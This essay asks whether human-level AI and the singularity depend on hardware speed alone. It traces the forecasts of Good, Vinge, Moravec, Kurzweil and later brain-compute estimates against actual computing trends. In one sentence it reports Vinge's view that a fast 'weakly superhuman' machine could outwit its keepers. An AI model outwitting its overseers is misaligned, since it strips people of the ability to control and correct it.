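# Does the singularity depend on computing speed alone? Hardware, software and the date of human-level AI

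## What the question asks and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive progress so fast that older models of the future fail. Most accounts place human-level AI, which could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a capable human, shortly before it. People who expect such machines have disagreed since at least the 1990s about what has to come first. Some think computers only need to become fast enough, while others think fast computers are the easy part and the date depends on someone finding the right software. The disagreement extends to how much computing a human brain does, and estimates of that have differed by a factor of ten billion or more.

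Both disagreements came up at a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Danny Hillis started the company, which made supercomputers out of thousands of processors working in parallel. Tamiko Thiel counts its 1986 Connection Machine and the model that followed as the first commercial supercomputers designed specifically for AI. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, briefly described the discussion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He cited a personal communication from Kurt Thearling and gave no head count, so the size of each camp is unknown.

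As one would expect from the title, the participants had little sympathy for arguments that machines cannot think. They broadly agreed that a mind can exist on something other than biological tissue, and that algorithms are central to its existence. They disagreed about the raw hardware power of the brain. A minority felt that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of it. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

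Vinge thought that if this last group was right, the singularity might never come, because hardware could stop improving while it was still too slow. Faster chips are more complicated, and engineers would eventually need machines to take over much of the design work. If machines were still far from clever enough to do it, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further, which Vinge wrote would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. If speeds instead kept doubling every eighteen months, a shortfall of ten orders of magnitude would only delay the singularity by about fifty years.

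### Good's machine and Vinge's dates

Vinge's idea of a runaway goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design one better than itself, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The term now usually means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round making the next one faster.

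Good did not think that speed would be enough to build the first such machine. Electronic pulses would probably become about a million times faster than the brain's, but the human cortex has some five billion neurons (Good's figure), each with thousands of connections, and they work in parallel. A machine to match it would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. Good was not certain of this, since neurons are unreliable and much of the brain's activity may be redundancy that reliable components would not need. Somebody would also have to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. Good guessed that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does if its designers chose the parameters correctly.

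Good expected that after one hard step, the rest would be largely a matter of money. In an earlier essay, Good (1962), the hard step was only to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. In 1965 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as one with human-level intelligence, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

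The word "singularity" took on this sense later, though Stanislaw Ulam recalled the mathematician John von Neumann using it in the 1950s for the point that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes Vinge in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the transition to the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole. By 1993 Vinge was describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to it, and thought that faster technology alone would bring only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

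Vinge listed four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. All but the biological route depend in large part on better hardware. Hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and largely for that reason Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years saying it was thirty years away, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

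A parenthesis in the same essay gives a reason not to derive those dates from the hardware trend alone. Vinge wrote that devising the software would probably be "a tricky process", with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would then arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. (Somebody might manage it sooner on weaker hardware by accepting a mind that thought slowly, but Vinge called this far-fetched.) On this account, hardware is a necessary condition, and software adds a delay of unknown length. The later date, 2030, therefore has less support than the earlier one. Given a brain estimate, meaning an estimate of the computing speed needed to match what the brain can do, one can use the trend to work out roughly when the hardware will exist, but not how long the false starts will last.

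### The units, and what the 1992 gaps amount to

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps a computer performs each second. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the fastest machine in its first ranking of the world's supercomputers was a CM-5 from Thinking Machines, the workshop's host. It ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s, or about 6×10^10 FLOP/s. LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list at 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s. It is 37 million times as fast as the CM-5, an increase of seven and a half orders of magnitude in thirty-three years.

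The positions at the workshop can be expressed as numbers if the CM-5 stands in for "the largest computers of 1992". The majority gave years rather than a ratio, so their row relies on an assumed doubling every eighteen months.

| Position in 1992 | Gap | Implied speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | LineShine in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to parity | up to 3 orders of magnitude | up to 6×10^13 | far past it |
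| Ten to forty years away | about 2 to 8 orders | 6×10^12 to 6×10^18 | past most of the range |
| Neurons compute far more | up to 10 orders | up to 6×10^20 | short by a factor of about 270 |

LineShine's score measures high-precision arithmetic, which AI mostly doesn't use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data center, with the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the site could in principle reach about 1.5×10^21. By that looser count, even the most pessimistic people at the workshop now have the hardware they thought was needed. The leveling-off that Vinge feared for the early 2000s did not stop computing speed from rising.

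Forecasters in the 1990s relied on Moore's law for this kind of extrapolation. Gordon Moore had described growth in the number of components on a chip, but Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used the version then common among forecasters, in which processor speed doubles every eighteen months. Over thirty-three years, that is twenty-two doublings, or a factor of about four million. The speed of the fastest supercomputer grew by more than that, mainly because it used more processors, so Good's guess about ultraparallel machines has held up rather well. The CM-5 had 1,024 processors and LineShine has 13.8 million cores, each only about 2,700 times as fast as a CM-5 processor.

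Price-performance, or how much computing a dollar buys, is often a more useful quantity for forecasting AI. Epoch AI finds that for AI chips it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers have also increased their spending about 3.5-fold a year. A date based on when computers will be fast enough therefore depends partly on how much people are willing to spend.

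The computing needed to run an AI system also differs from the computing needed to make one. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system, and brain estimates nearly always measure this. For example, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second to get 2×10^16 calculations a second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a system, a process in which a program adjusts itself over enormous numbers of examples. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

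The estimate for the brain is a speed, while the figure for training is an amount of work, so they can't be compared directly. Dividing the work by the speed gives the time training would take. A computer running at Kurzweil's figure for the brain would need about 800 years to train Grok 4. A machine can therefore be fast enough to run a mind but far too slow to train one. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI from a brain estimate alone is assuming that training will take little computation, or that it won't be needed, for example because engineers will copy a particular brain.

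### Three questions that run together

Whether the singularity depends on computing speed alone is three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another.

The workshop was arguing about whether hardware sets the date of human-level AI, and this is the question for which an estimate of the brain's computing power matters most. If the software arrives soon after the computers do, an error of three orders of magnitude in the estimate moves the forecast by about fifteen years, assuming computing power doubles every eighteen months. If the software is late, the same error may not move the forecast at all, because the hardware will already be available either way.

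The question is whether speed alone would carry a human-level machine beyond us. If such a machine ran a million times faster than a human mind, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Vinge called this kind of machine "weakly superhuman" and did not doubt that it could outwit its keepers. But most of what his 1993 essay says about life after the singularity concerns "strong" superhumanity, which involves a different kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight.

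Good does not specify in his definition whether progress after that point needs more hardware. A "better machine" could mean a better program or a bigger computer, though elsewhere in the paper he imagines a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment". By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Self-improvement that required a new data center at each step would therefore be slow, while self-improvement through better software could in principle be much faster.

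Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated much of this on the Extropians email list, with Vinge taking part. The economist Robin Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and objected that history does not fit. Progress had quickened enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. Computers then became vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to have a noticeable effect. If they came to have thousands and then millions of times humanity's computing power, problem-solving might grow in proportion, provided that people could also give them problem-solving methods as powerful as our own. Hanson answered that even then,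 computing power growing at its usual pace gives a doubling about every two years, which is fast but perhaps not the runaway that Vinge described.

Hanson's arithmetic is a problem for the view that hardware alone drives progress, both before and after human-level AI. Finney's proviso matters as much, because it concerns software. Vinge himself reduced the idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be harder for us to understand than past advances. Neither claim includes a date or a speed, as Hanson complained, so people have looked for them in four other places.

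Moravec and Kurzweil hold that hardware determines when human-level AI arrives. They estimate how much computing the brain does, find the year in which that much computing becomes affordable, and expect the software to follow. Others accept this reasoning but think the brain estimate is too low, because the usual counts leave out a great deal of computing done by single neurons. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with making an intelligence explosion go well, suspected that AI is "primarily a software problem", and by 1998 Vinge ranked a failure to manage software complexity as the second most likely future. The remaining view is that computing power and better methods multiply each other, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and the date by which either is sufficient depends on the other.

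## The view that hardware sets the date

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was trying to make a robot see, using a computer that ran just under 1 million instructions per second (MIPS). It was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that seeing hardware as the obstacle went against the usual opinion in AI. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

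Moravec came to think that slow computers were holding AI back. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at about the rate at which researchers get faster machines, and that once hardware as powerful as the brain is cheap, people will find the software for it without a long delay. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argued that writing that software needed no great theory, because evolution had reached human intelligence in small steps, each of which worked well enough to survive, and engineers could take a similar route much faster.

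### Thirty years at one MIPS

Much of the evidence came from vision, where Moravec could say how much computing each level of skill had taken. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a complicated gray patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. Software for reading printed text had a similar history. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programmers were still writing the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The argument that faster computers changed the software as well as speeding it up, by letting people replace rules they had written with settings the program had learned, has held up very well.

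Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990 while AI made rather little progress, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Moravec replied that AI researchers hadn't been using the more powerful machines. His *Power and Presence* (1998) reports that AI programs ran on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Computer prices fell about as fast as these budgets, so a typical program had about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years computers began to recognize speech and robots began to drive themselves across the country.

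Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, was interested but not convinced, arguing that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, then firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed it up. Hanson also suspected that the sample was biased. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these needed so much computing, and had chosen problems where the difficulty was how much a program knew. There was no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow processor speed.

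Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". He considered what would happen if the number of researchers fell from 1,000 to ten, each with a supercomputer. The hardware would be ready in year 14 instead of year 20, but he doubted ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that if a crowd of researchers could work as efficiently as a few, the best plan would be to stop now and hire millions of them once hardware became cheap enough. So even on Moravec's account, hardware sets the date only if enough people work on the software in the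 meantime.

### From the retina to the whole brain

To get a date, Moravec needed to know how much computing the brain does. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did something similar. Its output runs to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. Each fiber reports on one patch of the image, signaling an edge or a movement there, and the whole retina processes about ten images a second. Moravec knew from his own field that a program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. This gives the retina's computing power:

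1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

This figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as large groups of neurons. It works out at only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

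The second step is the weaker of the two. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and he assumed that evolution gets about as much computing from one large cell as from two half its size. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space. He roughly counted 10^16 signals a second between groups of cortical cells. Later, more detailed models of the retina also need more computing than Moravec allowed.

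Moravec thought chess supported his figure for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and would presumably have found one-tenth or one-hundredth plausible too.

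Better chess programs have since made the comparison look worse. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports that Stockfish, a modern program, would play at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486, a personal computer available in 1994. By Moravec's own figures, personal computers of about that date ran at 10 to 30 MIPS. If a 30-MIPS machine can match Kasparov, then on Moravec's reasoning Kasparov was using about one three-millionth of his brain's power. The chess result shows only how much computing one program needed. A hardware overhang exists when there is far more computing available than the missing software would need. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a follow-up to the same experiment, puts the overhang in chess at about ten years.

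### The length of the wait

By 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's figure. He didn't expect anyone to use them to imitate a human, because it made no sense to spend a $20 million machine on one when there were already billions of people. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected them to reach that price in the 2020s and to be in home computers before 2030.

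The calculation behind any forecast of this kind is:

years to wait = log2(computing required ÷ computing available) × doubling time

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of required to available computing power. In an example Moravec gave in his exchange with Hanson, a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The ratio is a million, and its base-2 logarithm is 19.9, so the wait is about 20 years.

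With the same numbers, the wait is 30 years if the doubling time is eighteen months and 40 years if it is two years. An error in the brain estimate matters much less. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, that adds 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at his rate. His date therefore depended more on the trend in prices than on his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing. Moravec had seen the doubling time fall from two years to one since the 1970s, and his graph showed no sign of a slowdown.

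The formula also assumes that doubling time stays constant, and it leaves out any delay in the software.

### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had tracked the price of computing since the 1980s, added such a delay. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the function of every region of the brain. He got 10^14 to 10^15 by scaling up from programs that did the work of particular regions, including Moravec's retina program and a simulation of part of the cerebellum, then raised the figure to be cautious.

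Copying a particular person's mind might require much more detail. Kurzweil estimated that it would take 10^19 calculations a second, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each, 10^2 signals a second and 10^3 calculations per signal. He didn't think human-level AI would need this much, and he wasn't very worried about being wrong, because if the estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come only about eight years later. Yearly doubling would take ten years to make up the difference, but Kurzweil expected the doublings to keep getting faster.

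Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person, in 2029. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. He also expected scientists to have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and engineers to use the methods found there to build human-level AI by the end of the decade. His forecast includes nearly ten years for software after the hardware becomes cheap. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient".

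He thought the software would take only this long because brain scanning was improving so quickly, with both the resolution and the amount of data doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that the book never converts this into a number of years, which would also require knowing how much understanding is needed and how quickly more data produces it. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, disputed the step from more data to more understanding.

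Kurzweil compared the computing that the world's factories would add in 2045 with the computing done by all human brains. He assumed 10 billion people at 10^16 calculations per second each.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Computing added each year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
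| All human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Ratio of machines to brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil decided that the second column describes a singularity and the first does not, but his calculation does not require this. AI Impacts observes that it is unclear why adding machines equal to the whole of humanity every year would not transform society, or why the transformation should wait until they were a billion times more powerful. If a ratio of a thousand is enough, Kurzweil's own growth rates put the singularity in the later 2030s. The factor of a billion is a guess about how much machine thinking it takes to disrupt human life, so the 2045 date can be no more reliable than that guess.

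It also depends on remarkably fast growth. Between the two columns, the computing that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of a billion in about thirteen years, which is thirty doublings, or one every five months.

### How the dates turned out

Moravec kept a candid record of his own forecasts. In the early 1970s he estimated that the brain performs 10^12 operations per second, and thought that a project on the scale of Apollo could build a machine that fast in about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he again suggested that human equivalence might arrive within a decade. By the mid-1980s nobody had funded an Apollo-scale project for AI, so he instead forecast when the hardware would become cheap.

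| Forecast | Speed needed | Price | Due | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10^12 | a few billion dollars | mid-1980s | late 1990s, in supercomputers |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | about 2010, with graphics chips |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | about 2024, with AI chips |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | a supercomputer | about 2010 | 2011 |
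| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 | not yet |

The last two prices of $1,000 can be checked against Epoch AI's figures for AI chips. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought chips that perform 1.4×10^12 "bit-operations" a second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved. With 8-bit numbers, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.75×10^14 operations a second. By this measure, $1,000 first bought Moravec's level of computing in about late 2024, or before 2023 if the price is in 1998 dollars, which were worth about twice as much. The comparison is generous because it uses peak speeds, leaves out the rest of the computer, and assumes that $1,000 can buy part of an H100 chip, which costs $26,000. Moravec also had general-purpose machines in mind. Still, an error of a factor of two or three would move the date by only a few years.

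Moravec was therefore about right on price, although the doublings were slower than he expected. Getting from 100 MIPS in the late 1990s to 100 million MIPS took a doubling roughly every fifteen or sixteen months. For graphics processors alone, Epoch AI found a doubling every two to three years. AI's move from general-purpose processors to chips built for parallel arithmetic made up some of the difference. Dan Clemmensen, another of the 1998 commentators, had suggested that specialized hardware might bring the power for human-level AI sooner.

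Computing power of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 is arriving later than Kurzweil predicted. At the end of 2025, chips costing $1,000 were 57 times too slow, a gap of 5.8 doublings. At Epoch AI's current doubling time of 1.7 years, they would reach 10^16 in about 2035. At the same rate, the 10^26 on which he based his 2045 date would arrive in about 2092. In a 2024 interview on Science Friday, Kurzweil kept both his 2029 and 2045 dates and thought the first might well come early.

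The claim is also that AI would follow once the hardware was fast enough, and it didn't. In the 1980s, Moravec thought 10^13 operations per second would be sufficient. $10,000 bought that much by about 2010, when AI was nowhere near human level. Supercomputers reached 10^14 by 2005 without leading to human-level AI either, though Moravec had predicted that nobody would use them for AI. His intermediate forecasts did badly too. He expected that by about 2010 there would be human-sized robots with 5,000 MIPS, which owners could program for almost any simple chore. Desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before then, but no company had such a robot to sell.

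When the price of 10^14 operations per second fell to $1,000, in about 2024, the best AI systems could converse fluently and write short programs, but they usually failed at software tasks that would take a skilled person more than about an hour. In late 2026 they often finish tasks that would take a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They are not yet human-level AI, but a date within a few years of Moravec's and Kurzweil's now looks quite likely. The hardware forecasters did much better than the many experienced AI researchers in the 1990s who thought a few centuries more believable.

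I would not conclude from this that their reasoning was right.

The hardware dates depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of the computer, and either choice could easily have been different. An estimate of 10^14 operations per second and a supercomputer give a date of 2005, 10^13 and a $10,000 computer give about 2010, and 10^16 and a $1,000 computer give about 2035. Moravec's target became a hundred times harder to meet between the 1980s and 1998, because he raised his brain estimate tenfold and cut the target price tenfold. His date hardly moved, because he had also found that the price of computing was falling faster.

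AI also improved differently than either of them described. Moravec assumed that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do one person's work. Companies now spend billions, because they can train a system once and run copies of it for millions of users. Moravec did foresee the copying, and he imagined that factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's would do the training. But a computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain would run at 10^17 operations per second, and would need about 160 years to train Grok 4. His formula had no term for training, which turned out to need far more computing than he allowed.

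Kurzweil expected the software to come from models of the brain's regions, but neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole brain. The AI systems of 2026 came mostly from training large artificial neural networks on text and other data. If a machine passes Kurzweil's test by 2029, it will do so without the brain models and about six years before $1,000 buys the computing he thought it would need.

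The order in which machines gained abilities is also mixed evidence. Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did master theorem proving long before housework, as he expected. But fluent conversation also came before housework, which computing speed alone doesn't explain. Conversation probably came first because there was an enormous amount of text to learn from and no comparable record of people using their hands.

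A weaker version of the hardware view still holds. The methods that worked needed vastly more computing than AI researchers had in 1990, and little evidence now supports McCarthy's belief that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. Cheap computing is therefore a condition for human-level AI, and was a good reason to expect faster progress after 1990 than before. But it doesn't follow that the software will appear once computers match the brain's computing power.

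## The view that neurons compute far more than is assumed

Moravec and Kurzweil both treated a neuron as a fairly simple device when they estimated the brain's computing power. Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, and Kurzweil allowed about 100 times as much. Some researchers think these estimates miss most of the brain's computing because it happens inside the cells. If so, computers are still far short of the brain, and both men's dates for human-level AI are decades too early. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected this.

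The highest estimates come from Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona who became interested in microtubules as a medical student in the early 1970s. Microtubules are hollow tubes that act as a cell's scaffolding and pull chromosomes apart when it divides. Each is a lattice of a protein called tubulin. Hameroff proposed that a tubulin can switch between states under the influence of its neighbors, and that patterns of these states process information. He gave the arithmetic in an interview, Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*:

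10^8 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switches a second = 10^15 operations a second per neuron

10^15 × 10^11 neurons = 10^26 operations a second for the brain

By this count, a single neuron does ten times as much computing as Moravec estimated for the whole brain, and about as much as one H100 chip.

The inputs to these estimates are uncertain. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website, gives 10^7 tubulins per neuron, each switching 10^9 times a second. Hameroff's *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014) gives 10^9 tubulins, each switching 10^7 times a second. The two differences cancel, so the total for the whole brain is 10^27 operations per second in both. All these figures are capacities, meaning what microtubules could do if every tubulin did something useful at every step.

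Hameroff concluded that AI's target had moved "far into the future", and told AI researchers to simulate a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, before worrying about a brain. By Vinge's reckoning, raising the requirement from Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second to 10^26 means a delay of about fifty years. Colossus 2 is some 67,000 times too slow to meet the higher figure.

### The theory behind the arithmetic

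Hameroff came to think that more computing would not explain consciousness by itself, and found what he thought was missing in the work of the physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose had argued from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, that human understanding cannot be a computation. He also proposed a physical process for it. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states or places at once. Penrose suggested that a superposition collapses by itself after a time

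τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational energy of the separation between the two versions. Larger superpositions therefore collapse sooner. On Penrose's proposal each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

Hameroff proposed that tubulins are what is in superposition and that signals from other neurons "orchestrate" them. He and Penrose named the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. They calculated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds, which matches a common brain rhythm, would require about 2×10^10 tubulins. If a thousandth of each neuron's tubulins are involved, that is about 20,000 neurons.

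If microtubules are ordinary computers, Hameroff's arithmetic implies that computer hardware will take longer to match the brain. Penrose's argument, if correct, would rule out human understanding in any ordinary computer, however fast. Kurzweil accepted neither position, and Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, recalls him going out of his way at a conference to say that Orch OR was totally wrong.

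### Counting dendrites, proteins and fats

Estimates of how much neurons compute can be very large even without quantum physics. Tim Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, argued in a blog post that a singularity was unlikely this century because Kurzweil's picture of the neuron was out of date. Neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites, which can produce their own electrical spikes and change how the rest of the cell responds. Dettmers therefore compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, a program common in image recognition that applies the same filters across all its input.

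The total came to about 10^21 FLOP/s, nearly all of it in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, mainly because each Purkinje cell there has about 100,000 connections and 1,000 dendrites. Dettmers left out protein signaling and gene regulation because they were too complicated to model, and so called the figure a lower bound.

Dettmers's estimate is high largely because he multiplied a neuron's connections by its dendritic branches, as if every connection needed a separate calculation with every branch. Most connections act on their own branch, so a program could add up their effects there and pass on the total. This alone would cut his figure for a Purkinje cell by a factor of several thousand. Dettmers also wrote that the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions, although he thought it relied on the cerebellum for predictions. If a machine could do without most of the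 cerebellum's work, it would need far less computing than his total.

Dettmers based his dates on the speed of the fastest supercomputer in a test meant to resemble practical work, 0.58×10^15 FLOP/s. That speed would have to double 21 times to reach his estimate for the brain. He calculated that this would happen in 2037 with fast growth, in 2053 if speed doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years. He thought the last date the most realistic because connections between chips were improving slowly. The peak speed of Colossus 2, counting low-precision operations, already exceeds his estimate for the brain. Practical speeds are lower, as Dettmers stressed, but even at a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would be only about one doubling short. He did not expect companies to build machines on this scale so soon.

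Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, counted molecules instead. If each of the brain's 10^11 cells has 10^7 proteins and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins), and each of these performs 100 operations a second, the brain performs 10^20 operations a second. Including lipids, the fatty molecules in cell membranes, raises the total to 10^25. Kirkpatrick suggested that computers might be able to emulate a brain around 2040.

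The lipid figure can't be right, because it relies on 2,000 square millimeters of membrane per cell. A membrane is about five millionths of a millimeter thick, so the membranes of 10^11 such cells would fill a cubic meter, several hundred times the volume of the brain. If the area should have been 2,000 square microns, the lipid total drops to 10^19. The protein figure is uncertain too, since Dettmers put the number of proteins in a human cell at 10 billion, a thousand times as many as Kirkpatrick did.

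### Imitating one neuron

In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London took a more careful approach, asking how large an artificial network has to be to predict what one neuron will do. Their paper is reprinted in Beniaguev (2023), *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

The neuron was itself a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites and many kinds of ion channels. The researchers fed it random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained networks to predict both from the inputs alone, one millisecond at a time. The first network to succeed had seven layers of 128 channels each and based each prediction on the last 153 milliseconds of input.

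The network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.991, meaning it had a 99.1% chance of giving a higher score to a random moment with a spike than to a random moment without one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. By comparison, a network with just one hidden unit was enough to reproduce a very simple textbook model of a neuron.

The researchers also traced the difficulty to the neuron's NMDA receptors. These let through a current that depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one input depends on which of its neighbors are active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer did as well as the deep one had before. This is good evidence that dendrites do more than add up their inputs.

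Beniaguev's deep network is much weaker evidence about how much computing a brain needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, noted that a model like this could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The network had around 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). At one operation per parameter every millisecond, 10^11 neurons would need 10^21 operations a second.

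But the size of an imitation depends on how well its design suits the job. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same data and built a model with features borrowed from real neurons, including a set of internal memories that fade at different rates. It reached the same accuracy on spikes with 53,000 parameters. A version that first added up neighboring inputs, as a dendritic branch does, needed about 8,000. Applying the same rough conversion to each gives:

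| Imitation of the same simulated neuron | Parameters | Implied speed of the brain (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | about 10 million | 10^21 |
| Standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 3×10^19 |
| Model with fading memories | 53,000 | 5×10^18 |
| The same, with branches | 8,000 | 8×10^17 |

The estimate fell by a factor of more than a thousand in two years, although nobody had learned anything new about the neuron. Even the last row may be too high, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. By Dettmers's count, 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny granule cells with about four dendrites each. However, the simulated neuron did not change its connections with experience, as a living one does, and modeling that learning would take some additional computation.

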